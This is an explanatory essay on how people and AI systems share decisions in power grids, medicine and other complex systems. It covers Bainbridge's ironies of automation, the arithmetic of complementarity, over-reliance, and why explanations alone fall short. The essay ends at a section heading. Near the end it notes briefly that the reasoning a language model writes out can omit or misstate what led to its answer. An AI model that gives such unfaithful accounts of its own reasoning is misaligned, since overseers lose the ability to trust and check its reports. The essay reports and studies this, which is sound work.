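# What People and AI Need from Each Other to Work Together in Complex Systems, and Why Explanation Is Not Enough

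## Background: people and AI in complex systems

Power grids, railways, hospitals and software companies all rely on people, machines, rules and organisations. Researchers call them *sociotechnical systems* because their results come from all these parts working together, not from the technology alone. Many of these systems now use AI to forecast demand, flag faults, propose a diagnosis or a repair, and sometimes carry out the repair. People still check, correct and answer for what the AI produces. In the early 1980s, psychologists and engineers were already asking what people need to do this job in automated factories and cockpits.

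### What makes these systems complex

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) compared decisions in power grids, railways and air traffic control, using scenarios analysed with the organisations that run those networks. It found that the decisions are much alike, although the physics differs. The parts of each network depend on one another, so a local change has distant effects. Moving a train to another track delays trains elsewhere, and opening a switch in one substation pushes current onto lines in the next region. Decisions must be made quickly, and goals conflict. For example, adding an aircraft to a sector of airspace makes better use of its capacity but gives more work to the controller who must keep the aircraft apart. Several people are each responsible for part of the decision, and all of them rely on forecasts of weather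 and human behaviour that may be wrong.

### Advising, acting with approval, acting under supervision

An AI system can take part in this work in three broad ways. It can advise, leaving a person to decide and act. It can act with approval, preparing the action and executing it once a person consents, an arrangement known in air traffic control as "management by consent". Or it can act under supervision, deciding and executing by itself while a person watches and steps in if needed. Some railway operators are exploring this third approach for rescheduling trains, with supervisors who review performance and adjust settings such as delay thresholds.

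Advice and approval both require a person to say yes, but someone who follows advice has to work through the plan's steps to carry it out, while someone who approves a plan may only have to press a button.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) divides the range differently, with a middle mode in which person and AI both observe, decide and act, and each keeps the other informed. Researchers disagree about whether such scales are useful at all. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, reports critics' objections that the scales treat people and machines as interchangeable and fix the division of work in advance. Defenders reply that the levels can change from moment to moment, and that designers need a systematic way to study how automation affects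 the people around it.

In grid control rooms, AI normally advises operators. PJM, which runs a large US grid, is not planning autonomous operation; its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, called the operator's discretion "more important than ever". Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reported that the US Department of Energy is funding tools that support operators in real time. Research prototypes already do more than advise. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent built on a language model that diagnoses a fault on a simulated grid, changes generator output or switches lines, recalculates the flows and repeats until no violation remains or it runs out of attempts. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reviews another prototype, which tests each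 fix in an isolated copy before applying it and can roll it back.

### A running example: the overloaded line

TenneT runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, and GridOptions is one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in regular use in its control room. On a sunny afternoon, solar parks may feed more power into a regional network than forecast, pushing one line close to its limit. A line that carries too much current heats up and expands until protective equipment disconnects it. Its current then moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. In the worst case, the failures cascade into a blackout.

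Operators guard against this with the *N-1 rule*, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. With every connection doubled, that leaves about half of the physical capacity for normal use. Koster (2025) observed eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts for a master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, and reports that operators sometimes let the load reach 100–120% of the N-1 limit for a while, which is 50–60% of what the equipment can physically carry. So an "overloaded" line is often one that would overload if something else failed, and operators have to judge whether to accept that risk for an hour.

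The operator has several remedies:

- **Switching.** Reconnecting lines inside a substation sends the current along other paths. This is cheap, though it wears the equipment, and the new layout must also satisfy the N-1 rule.
- **Redispatch.** Power producers in the right places change their output, for which the grid company compensates them. This takes lengthy communication.
- **Giving up redundancy.** The operator isolates part of the network for a time and accepts that one more failure there could cut off supply.
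- **Waiting.** Prices or weather may soon relieve the line anyway.

Each remedy has what Mussi and colleagues call a *last time to decide*, which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. Suppose the line will disconnect at 14:40. If switching takes ten minutes and redispatch takes 45, the operator can decide on switching as late as 14:30 but must decide on redispatch by 13:55. An operator who waits for better information therefore loses the slower remedies first.

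Today the operator mostly finds a remedy by drawing on experience and testing ideas by hand in a simulator. The operator also works with other people. At TenneT, a regular operator looks after one region and its maintenance, and a senior operator takes over the harder overloads. Substation crews need warning before anyone moves a switch near them. Producers, regional distribution companies and neighbouring grid operators may also be part of the solution. The operator's authority changes with the state of the grid. In an alert, producers can refuse a request to cut output and the operator must pay them to do it, but in an emergency the operator can instruct them to.

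*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes how an operator would work with an AI assistant. The operator monitors the network at five-minute resolution, and the AI helps identify situations that need attention. It recommends a remedy for a given problem, with the predicted effect and a level of confidence. The operator then accepts the recommendation, asks for more information or an explanation, or looks for an alternative, using either a second AI tool for exploring options or manual simulation.

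GridOptions is similar to that assistant but more modest. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes its first version, which covered nine substations and had about an hour in the evening to prepare plans for the next day. The program treats every permitted network layout at every time step as a point, and gives each move from one point to the next a penalty. The penalty is a weighted sum of five things the operators care about: the load on the lines with the grid intact, the load after one failure, how often the layout changes, how far it departs from the standard one, and how many switches each change involves. The path through the day with the lowest total penalty becomes a plan. The program repeats this with many different sets of weights, groups similar results and shows the operator about 20 to 30 plans in a table.

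There is thus no single best plan. Each plan is good under some weighting of the goals, and the operator supplies that weighting by choosing one, perhaps using information the program didn't have. Even this kind of help is still rare. NESO, Britain's system operator, found that tools for optimising the layout of a grid are still used only in test environments or for limited control room support.

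### From the ironies of automation to explainable AI

The field's founding text is *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. Designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

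Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. It also tends to be necessary when something unusual has gone wrong, so an operator who has had little practice needs more skill than average. An operator who must step in suddenly also has no time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Monitoring is difficult too. Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And a person cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer was given the job because it decides faster and on more dimensions than a person can. The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training,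 because their operators rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge drew this five-page argument from process plants and flight decks and ran no experiment for it, but later research supports its core. The National Academies cite a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results while everything works but also increases dependence on it, which may make results worse when it fails. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the idea to the remedies used in human factors, such as training and procedures, which can also enlarge the problem they are meant to solve.

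The ironies also apply to an AI that only advises. Bainbridge had already observed that people following a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking the problem through. The grid operator who picks from a list of plans is also following a computer's advice.

A second line of work began with *Cognitive systems engineering*, a 1983 paper that its journal later reprinted (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999). It moved the analysis of people and machines from the physical level to the mental work involved. In 1985, Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* applied this approach to the expert systems of the day, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. Woods imagined a typical system that asks the user for data, offers a solution and perhaps justifies it. The user then accepts or overrides the solution. The designers judge the system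 by how often its solutions are right. The user is left to gather data and filter out bad answers, with full responsibility for the outcome but little practical power over it.

Woods proposed treating person and machine as one *joint cognitive system* and judging it by their joint performance, which should be better than either could achieve alone. A more accurate machine does not guarantee this, and the pair can even do worse than the machine alone, depending on how often the machine raises an alarm and how busy the person is. Design should therefore start from the weak point in the existing work. If operators settle too early on a familiar remedy, a machine that gives only one answer may narrow their search further, so a tool that offers several different plans suits the problem better. Woods was reasoning from models and a few studies, and said that very little was known about how well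 people filter a machine's solutions.

Explanation was already an issue then. An expert system could print the chain of rules behind its conclusion, but Woods had met developers who worried that this would help competitors copy the product. The machine-learning models that later displaced such systems consist of large numbers of values adjusted during training, so they have no rules to print. The field of *explainable AI* developed in response, to find ways of making the output of these models intelligible. DARPA, the US defence research agency, started a large programme on it in 2017. Explainability came to look like the main condition for people and AI to decide together. In *Explainability is not Enough*, Waefler and Schmid (2020) drew on work psychology to argue that it is necessary but not sufficient.

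### Kinds of explanation

An *explanation* here means information an AI system gives about why it produced an output. Explanations answer different questions. Some show which inputs mattered most, such as a highlighted region in a medical scan or, on the grid, the two solar parks whose forecasts drove the recommendation. Others describe what would have changed the result ("with 10% less sun, no switching") or show similar past cases. Rule traces and written rationales set out the steps behind an output. Explanations can also show how actions serve a goal. In an example from Mussi and colleagues, an instruction to cut a region's load by 20% comes with an account of how starting local generators and rerouting power would achieve it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as giving evidence for and against a range of options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

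All of these concern a single output. A general explanation describes how the system behaves across cases, including where it tends to fail.

The audience for explanations also varies. An operator needs an explanation while there is still time to decide, whereas a manager or regulator may need one months later, after an accident. These later explanations are often unavailable. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports one expert's view that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

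Explanation is only one of five ways that Mussi and colleagues describe to make an AI system transparent to its user. The AI can also let people explore a problem themselves, prompt them to reflect, show them their own decision-making habits, or have an intuitive interface. GridOptions so far does little to prompt reflection or show people their habits, and these two approaches remain proposals more than tested methods.

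### Basic terms

Much of the literature calls a person and an AI system working in this way a "team", but that term is disputed. "Joint activity" describes the same work without assuming that the two are a team.

| Term | Meaning | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Joint activity | Work in which the parties must coordinate because what each does depends on the other | The size of the output cut to request depends on the assistant's switching plan, and the plan depends on the cut |
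| Complementarity | Person and AI together do better than either does alone | The assistant finds an unfamiliar layout; the operator adapts it to a repair missing from the data |
| Over-reliance | Following the AI when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right | The operator accepts a plan that a quick check of their own would have ruled out |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting the AI when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong | The operator distrusts a sound switching plan and pays for an unnecessary redispatch |
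| Mental model | A person's working picture of how a system behaves, including where it fails | The operator expects poor proposals when measurements are missing |
| Common ground | Knowledge and assumptions that partners share and know they share | The assistant's data include today's maintenance, and the operator can see that they do |
| Situation awareness | Knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely next | The line is near its limit, one failure would overload it, and clouds will bring relief within the hour |
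| Observability | How well a partner's current state and activity can be seen | The screen shows that the assistant is still calculating, from data ten minutes old |
| Predictability | How well a partner's next actions can be anticipated | The operator can count on the assistant to try switching before redispatch |
| Directability | How well a partner's actions can be changed while the work is going on | The operator rules out one substation and gets a new plan in time to use it |
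| Meaningful human control | The system responds to human reasons, and its actions trace back to people who understand it and can answer for it | The plan changes when the operator gives a hospital's supply priority, and the person who approves it understands the tool's limits |
| Accountability | An identified person's or organisation's duty to justify an outcome and bear its consequences | After a blackout, the grid company must justify the switching to the regulator |
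| Deskilling | Loss of ability because the AI now does the work that kept the ability in practice | After years of choosing from lists, an operator cannot devise a plan when the tool is down |

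## Deciding whether a person and an AI should share the task

An organisation that has an AI system for some task must decide whether people should work with it at all, and on which cases. There are four basic arrangements:

- **Person alone.** This suits tasks where the AI is much weaker, lacks essential data, or gives answers that take as long to check as to work out. It also keeps people in practice.
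- **AI alone.** This is usually the fastest and cheapest arrangement. It suits tasks where mistakes are small and easy to reverse, or where the AI is so much better that people mostly make its answers worse.
- **AI advice on every case.** GridOptions works like this. The person can add knowledge that the AI lacks, and somebody has considered each decision. The price is that the person must judge every time whether to believe the AI.
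- **Cases divided between them.** People spend their time where they help most and don't have to second-guess the AI on the rest. But somebody must be able to tell in advance which cases should go to whom.

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) divides work between people and AI by the risk and complexity of the task. The AI works alone on simple tasks with little at stake. People supervise it on routine tasks where errors are dangerous. On tasks that are both complex and dangerous, a person leads and the AI looks for flaws in the person's reasoning. This is a sensible first sort, but an organisation still has to measure how much its own staff would add to a particular AI.

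### Counting the right answers

Take 1,000 past cases whose correct answers are now known, and have an operator and an AI answer each one without seeing the other's answer. Suppose they do as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator right** | 740 | 60 |
| **Operator wrong** | 160 | 40 |

The operator alone gets 800 right and the AI alone gets 900. Now let the AI advise on every case while the operator decides. Let *a* be the share of the 160 AI-only-right cases in which the operator follows the AI, and *b* the share of the 60 operator-only-right cases in which the operator holds firm. Then:

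Joint correct answers = 740 + 160*a* + 60*b*

An operator who always sided with whoever was right would reach 960, which is the ceiling. To do better than the AI alone, the pair needs 740 + 160*a* + 60*b* > 900, or:

160*a* + 60*b* > 160

This is the same as 60*b* > 160(1 − *a*). The left side is the number of AI errors the operator corrects, and the right side is the number of correct AI answers the operator rejects.

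If an operator follows the AI in 90% of the cases where only the AI is right, they must reject its answer in about 27% of the cases where only the AI is wrong for the pair to match the AI working by itself. The second figure rises to 53% if the operator follows the AI in only 80% of the first set of cases, and to 80% if they follow it in 70%. At 62.5% or below, the pair can't beat the AI even if the operator rejects its answer in every case where only the AI is wrong.

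A general attitude of trust or distrust does not help. If the operator sides with the AI in a fixed share *p* of disagreements, whoever is right, the total is 800 + 100*p*, which never exceeds 900. To exceed 900, the operator has to be able to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

Doing better than the operator alone is much easier, since it requires 160*a* + 60*b* > 60. An operator who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would get 850 cases right. This would look like a success in a trial that compared operators with and without the AI, although the AI alone would have got 50 more right.

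Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved the general form of this condition. When the AI is the more accurate partner, the pair is more accurate than either member alone if and only if the person corrects more AI errors than they introduce. The proof assumes that when the person and the AI agree, their shared answer is the final one, so in the example the 740 stay right and the 40 stay wrong. The arithmetic here also assumes that the operator's own judgement is the same with or without the AI's answer on the screen, that all errors are equally serious, that checking takes no time or resources, and that future cases resemble past ones.

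The assumption about agreement sometimes fails in practice. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical datasets in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. In the spinal X-ray dataset, the final decision was right in 10 of the 14 readings where doctor and AI had both been wrong, and wrong in 16 of the 177 where both had been right.

The pair beat both members in three of the seven datasets, and in all three the doctors alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the counts reported by Campagner and colleagues suggest that the doctors relied on it too little. They kept 85–91% of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong (*b*), but adopted the AI's answer in only 16–41% of the cases where it alone was right (*a*). For knee scans, *a* was 0.16 and *b* was 0.91. Campagner and colleagues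 instead describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The doctors may have under-relied on the AI partly because they had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing its answer. All four datasets also used a simulated AI, so doctors might behave differently with a tool they know.

### What the experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

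In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, combining people and AI led to a loss (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it led to an estimated gain (*g* = 0.19). That gain rests on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well the combinations did.

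The strongest influence was whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One research group used the same design and an equally accurate AI for two different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone, the AI got 73%, and the pair got 69%. People identifying birds got 81% right alone, the AI again got 73%, and the pair got 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Another reason is that the further ahead the AI is, the more cases there are in which only the AI is right, and the more accuracy people lose when they overrule it by mistake.

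All of these experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most tested classifiers, programs that assign each case to a category. So they are evidence about older systems, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also points out. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task.

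In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. Dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. Explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone, which differs from the 2024 result. These are associations across very different studies, so they can't show that either feature caused the improvement.

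*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* provides the main evidence for sharing the task. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed results from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right. Working with GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, raised their scores by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% alone, raised them by 16. People improved even on questions the model could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

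Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to older data on 1,621 people who received AI advice with explanations but could not reply. These pairs did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The contrast suggests that conversation can produce right answers that neither partner had at the start, including in some of the 40 cases that both get wrong in the example. If so, a pair working on a problem together could exceed 960, which is the ceiling only for choosing between two answers. But both models are old by late-2026 standards, and it's uncertain whether people could add as much to a model that rarely fails such questions.

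### Where complementarity comes from

If a person and an AI always made the same mistakes, neither could help the other. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces differences between human and AI mistakes to two sources.

**The person and the AI may have different information.** A radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical history, while the AI may have only the scan. In one experiment, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and people saw its estimate along with a photograph of the house. A grid operator may have heard by phone that a repair is running late. The AI may also have information that the operator lacks, such as sensor readings that no screen shows.

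**Different abilities.** Two partners with the same information may still process it differently. An AI can compare thousands of network layouts and notice very small variations in data. People can learn from a few examples and reason about causes in new situations.

These differences create only a potential gain. Hemmer and colleagues divide it into cases that the weaker partner could have solved and cases that neither could solve alone. In the example, the operator could correct 60 of the AI's 100 errors, and neither could solve the other 40 alone. If their errors were independent, the operator could correct 80, leaving only 20 that both got wrong. The operator and the AI therefore tend to fail on the same cases, which reduces the number of errors the operator can correct by a quarter.

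A person's advantage over the AI in ability can disappear with the next model, and an advantage in information lasts only until somebody gives the AI the missing data. If operators are correcting the AI because they know about late repairs, the organisation may do better to add those repairs to the AI's data.

### Dividing the cases

If people outperform the AI mainly in cases that someone can recognise beforehand, the organisation can send those cases to people and leave the rest to the AI. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases involve maintenance missing from the AI's data. They include 50 of the 60 cases that only the operator gets right, and 10 of the 160 that only the AI gets right. The AI alone would get 900 of the 1,000 right, so giving these 100 cases to the operator and the rest to the AI yields 900 + 50 − 10 = 940 correct answers. To reach 940 through advice, an operator who followed every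 correct AI answer would also have to reject the AI's answer in 40 of the 60 cases that only the operator gets right, whereas dividing the cases means nobody has to judge whether to believe the AI.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested one way of sharing the task between radiologists and AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that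 a single radiologist read about 90% of the examinations.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main question was whether screening with AI would miss more cancers that were then diagnosed before the next screening. The rate of these cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit set in advance, but did not show a decrease. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%.

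This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment, because it comes from routine screening and follows women long enough for later cancers to appear. It doesn't prove complementarity, since no group had its mammograms read by the AI alone. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from the effect of the marks on the images. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and the AI allocated the radiologists' attention among them.

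### The case for leaving the person out

If the AI is clearly better than the person, the evidence so far suggests that adding the person tends to make decisions worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that this has happened repeatedly on decision tasks with checkable answers, except where someone deliberately designed the collaboration to prevent it.

The gap between AI and human performance can be very large. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO works through a case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it solved 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians with reference materials solved 36%. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

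The study may overstate this gap. The physicians were generalists, and a hospital would send the hardest cases to specialists. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that in an earlier version of the study, the physicians could not use textbooks or a search engine. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the cases were simulations, which did not establish what happens to patients, and that a hospital study is still to come.

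Even so, the scores suggest that a physician has little room to improve on a strong AI. Suppose both scores came from the same hard cases and the errors were independent. In every 100 cases, only the AI would be right in about 53 and only the physician in about 6. Even if the physician kept all of their own correct answers, they would have to accept the AI's answer in nearly nine in ten of the cases where only the AI was right for the pair to do better than the AI alone. That share rises as the AI improves.

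People are also slow, expensive and often scarce. Breast radiologists are in short supply, and in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which met the study's standard for being no worse. When radiologists spend time confirming what the AI would have got right anyway, they have less time for patients who need them.

### Reasons to keep a person

**Rare cases.** An AI can be better than a person on average and still make rare mistakes that are obvious to people and very harmful, so counting all errors equally may undervalue the person. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts very reliably whether someone will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Suppose an operator corrects 30 AI errors and introduces 32 new ones. The pair makes two more errors than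 the AI would alone. But if two of the corrected errors would have caused blackouts, each as harmful as 20 ordinary mistakes, and an ordinary mistake counts as one unit of harm, the operator has prevented 68 units and caused 32.

But people also see exceptions where there are none, and, as Bainbridge pointed out, they struggle to stay vigilant while waiting for a rare error. The argument for having a person catch exceptions is therefore strongest when that person has a separate source of information about them, and weak when they watch the same data as the AI.

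**Values.** Some decisions have no correct answer. The GridOptions operator who accepts a heavier load on a line to operate fewer switches is weighing one goal against another. Afroogh and colleagues add that patients may want a human doctor's attention even if an AI diagnoses equally well. When conflicts between goals are foreseeable, advocates of AI alone can argue that people could set the priorities in advance and let the AI apply them. People would still need to decide how to handle conflicts they had not foreseen.

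**Legitimacy.** People affected by a decision may be entitled to have it made by someone who has the authority to make it and can be asked to justify it. For example, a grid operator has the authority to order producers to cut output in an emergency. An AI does not gain this kind of authority by being accurate, and a person who approves whatever the AI proposes adds little legitimacy.

**Correlated failure.** Copies of one AI model can all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas different operators make different mistakes. If every control region used the same assistant and it misread the same faulty forecast, every region would receive bad advice at once. An average error rate of 10% doesn't show whether errors are scattered or simultaneous, and simultaneous errors are far more dangerous on a connected network. People can guard against them only if they form some judgements of their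 own. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) advises teams to decide in advance when to get independent judgements before the person and the AI communicate. A second AI built on different data could also offer some protection.

### Why complementarity should not be the only test

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) objects to treating complementarity as the standard that every arrangement has to meet. Complementarity is a relative measure, so a poor doctor and a poor AI can pass by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It can be calculated only once the correct answers are known, so it can't help an operator decide at 13:50 whether to believe a plan. An overall gain can hide a loss for one group of patients. The measure also leaves out effort, so a pair passes if it gets 905 cases right instead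 of 900, even if checking takes up the operator's whole day.

Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as fairness, how well it holds up when the AI is updated, and the resources needed to achieve the gain.

The test can also be too strict. If law, ethics or safety rules out using the AI alone, the useful comparison is between people working with the AI and people working without it. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this weaker standard for such cases. The Swedish trial met it, because radiologists working with AI found more cancers while doing little more than half of the reading.

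## What explanations contribute and where they fall short

Explanations should help an operator tell an AI's good recommendations from its bad ones, because an operator who sees why the AI recommends a plan can notice a bad reason and reject the plan. Waefler and Schmid argue that people need explanations but also much more, because judging recommendations is only part of their job.

### Four tasks for the person

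Waefler and Schmid list four tasks that people usually have when they make decisions with an AI. They verify its suggestions, improve the system, learn from it, and take responsibility for the final decision, including its compliance with the law and ethical standards. Waefler and Schmid applied their argument to a scenario in digital pathology, where doctors diagnose diseases from scanned tissue samples on a screen, but did not test it in an experiment.

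One job in this field is to search lymph nodes for tumour cells after a surgeon removes a colon cancer. Linköping University describes an AI tool that helps with this. Suppose such a tool marks a cluster of cells and reports that the cancer has spread.

When an AI tool marks the cells it has identified as tumour, a pathologist can check them much more quickly than searching the whole slide. But if the tool reports no tumour, there are no cells to mark, and a pathologist who wants to be sure must search the slide as before. Checking the marked cells also still requires the training to recognise a tumour cell.

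Explanations can also reveal faults in the AI. If the tool keeps marking folds in the tissue, the pathologist has found a fault its developers should know about. But the system will improve only if the pathologist has a way to report the fault and someone retrains the model and tests whether the new version is better. Schmid's research group has worked on connecting these steps. *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* (Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid, 2020) sets out a roadmap towards "companions" for medical diagnosis that combine explanation with interactive machine learning, in which users correct a model as they work with it.

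A pathologist might learn from the tool by noticing that it marks a pattern they tend to overlook. But the explanation can't show whether the diagnosis was right, so the pathologist would need later test results to judge whether the pattern is worth remembering. They would then need practice in spotting it unaided.

Finally, the pathologist signs the report. The marked cells give them a reason they can record and repeat to the surgeon. Taking responsibility also requires the authority to overrule the tool and enough time to do so.

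All of this takes effort, and Waefler and Schmid argue that people make that effort when the design of their task motivates them. Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler (2025), in *Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that people working with AI often underperform because their tasks lack such design, but they offer criteria for evaluating systems and do not test that claim. Waefler and Schmid also point out that people at work rarely decide alone. A pathologist may consult a colleague who has never seen the AI's screen, so the explanation has to make sense when the pathologist passes it on.

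Researchers have tested little of this in pathology. *The Explainability Paradox*, a study of how users in the field respond to explanation techniques, noted that very few other studies had looked at the techniques' intended users. The large experiments used other tasks, and nearly all concern verification.

### Persuasion without discrimination

Early studies seemed to show that explanations work, because people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that in each of these studies the AI alone would have done better than both. In a nutrition task, for example, people scored 46% alone, the AI scored 75% alone, and the two together scored 74%. People could have achieved such gains just by following the AI more often, without understanding its reasons.

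Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They had 1,626 people judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who received advice saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the influential words in a review or argued for an answer to a logic question. Experts wrote some of the explanations and the AI generated others.

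Bansal and colleagues found that people working with an AI were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone in every condition, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure, to make people hesitate, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

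The effects need not cancel out. In the 1,000 cases used earlier, the pair gets 740 + 160*a* + 60*b* right, where *a* is how often the operator follows the AI when only the AI is right, and *b* is how often the operator holds firm when only the operator is. Suppose that without explanations *a* is 0.90 and *b* is 0.50, and that persuasive explanations raise *a* to 0.95 but lower *b* to 0.10:

| | *a* | *b* | Joint correct answers |
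|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 0.90 | 0.50 | 740 + 144 + 30 = 914 |
| With persuasive explanations | 0.95 | 0.10 | 740 + 152 + 6 = 898 |

The operator accepts eight more correct answers but misses 24 more errors. Together, the operator and the AI go from slightly more accurate than the AI alone, which gets 900 right, to slightly less accurate. The explanations would do no harm only if *b* stayed at or above about 0.37.

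A clinical trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023 tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a biased AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when a deliberately biased AI gave them predictions without explanations, a figure that *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* also cites. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points when the AI explained its predictions. The explanations did not reduce accuracy further, but they did little to help clinicians recognise the bias.

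People may not notice that an explanation has failed to help them. Truss and Schmitt (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people the output of five explanation methods, with and without a language model's description of what the output meant. The descriptions raised participants' sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. Because these ratings measure how people felt about the explanations, a developer who used them to choose between explanations could easily pick the most persuasive one.

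### Slow, out of date or unfaithful

An explanation also takes time to check. The Linköping researchers' rule for pathology is that checking the AI must take less time than doing the task without it. Written explanations can easily break this rule. In a radiology experiment described below, patient descriptions averaged 55 words, and the AI's step-by-step explanations of its diagnoses averaged 189. An operator who receives a plan at 13:50 and must decide on redispatch by 13:55 may have time to read the reasons for the plan or to test it in a simulator, but probably not both.

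Even an accurate explanation describes a finished calculation. Suppose the assistant based its plan on the 13:40 measurements, and clouds have since cut solar output. The explanation still gives the true reasons for the plan, but the plan may no longer be needed. The operator would also have to know how old the data are, which changes would overturn the recommendation, and whether the assistant is already working on a new one.

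Some explanations describe the model's calculation incorrectly. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the output, are a common example. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* warns that some of these maps are noisy and can change substantially after a tiny change to the image, and that none of them prove a model is clinically reliable. The reasoning that a language model writes out can also omit or misstate what led to its answer.

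### Skin images: lay people and physicians

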